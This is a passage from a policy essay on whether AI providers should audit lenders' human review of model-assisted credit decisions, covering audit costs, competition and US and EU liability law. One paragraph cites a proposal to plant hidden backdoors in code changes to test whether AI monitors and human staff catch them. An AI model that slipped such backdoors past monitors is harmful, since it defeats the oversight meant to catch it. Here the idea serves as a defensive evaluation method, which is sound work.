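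Large customers, by contrast, read the terms and can refuse them. The Pentagon wouldn't accept even two limits on use. A bank is more likely to agree to an audit, partly because banks ask the same of their own suppliers. US regulators' 2023 guidance tells them to consider negotiating audit rights. An independent auditor who keeps the files away from the provider would also address the bank's most reasonable concern, which is that the provider would see them.

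A bank could fairly ask whether the provider tests its own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, to measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human staff at AI companies. It reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test of those staff. A provider that first published its own results would be in a better position to ask for a bank's results.

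Competition is the hardest objection to answer. The test costs little, since reviewing 40 files at ten minutes each takes under seven hours a quarter, plus the auditor's fee. The 21 officers cost much more, and a lender could make do with one by choosing a rival provider that never asks about them. No contract can remove that temptation, so it would take a law or a standard shared by the main providers.

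Still, some lenders would benefit from the evidence. In Europe, a lender accused of letting software alone make its decisions could show a court its test results, which would be far more convincing than a list of approvals. Insurers might charge the lender less for the same reason. Providers could start with these customers and with uses where a mistake does the most damage.

### Whether a provider becomes liable for what it learns

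A provider's lawyers may advise it not to look for problems, because a company that knows about a problem is easier to sue. In US law, knowledge alone usually isn't enough to make a company liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their services and failing to stop it. The plaintiffs needed to show conscious and culpable participation. The case concerned an antiterrorism statute, but the Court relied on general principles of aiding and abetting.

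Knowledge matters more under some other rules. A company that supplies something to a customer it knows is likely to use it dangerously can be liable for negligent entrustment, though it is unsettled whether access to a hosted model counts as supplying a thing. A company that takes on the job of protecting other people can also be liable if it does the job carelessly and makes matters worse. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, describes both rules as covering physical harm, so they are a greater concern for a provider that audits hospitals than for one that audits lenders.

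For credit, the provider could count as a creditor under Regulation B, the rule against credit discrimination, if a court decided that it took part in the lender's decisions. Even then, it would be responsible for another creditor's violation only if it knew or had "reasonable notice" of the practice before getting involved. An audit that uncovered discrimination would give it that knowledge, and so might many complaints that it chose not to read. Where a law requires knowledge, courts can also treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, as the Supreme Court did in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*.

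EU law offers a partial model for protecting companies that check how their services are used. Under the Digital Services Act, online intermediaries don't lose their immunity for users' content just because they investigate illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, though it isn't clear that this covers a company selling access to a model. The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and don't require the injured person to prove that the maker knew of a defect, so not knowing would do little to protect a provider. However, these rules cover harms like injury and property damage, not a refused loan.

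The provider's own contract also gives it a reason to audit human review and act on what it finds. Anthropic's customers must defend it against third-party claims over uses that violate its usage policy, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own willful misconduct or violation of law. If a provider learned that a lender's human review was only a formality, did nothing and kept collecting fees, a plaintiff would have a much better argument than if the provider had followed a written schedule of corrections. The contract can also state that an audit doesn't certify the lender's decisions and that the lender remains responsible for them. That statement would bind the lender but not a rejected applicant, who never signed it.
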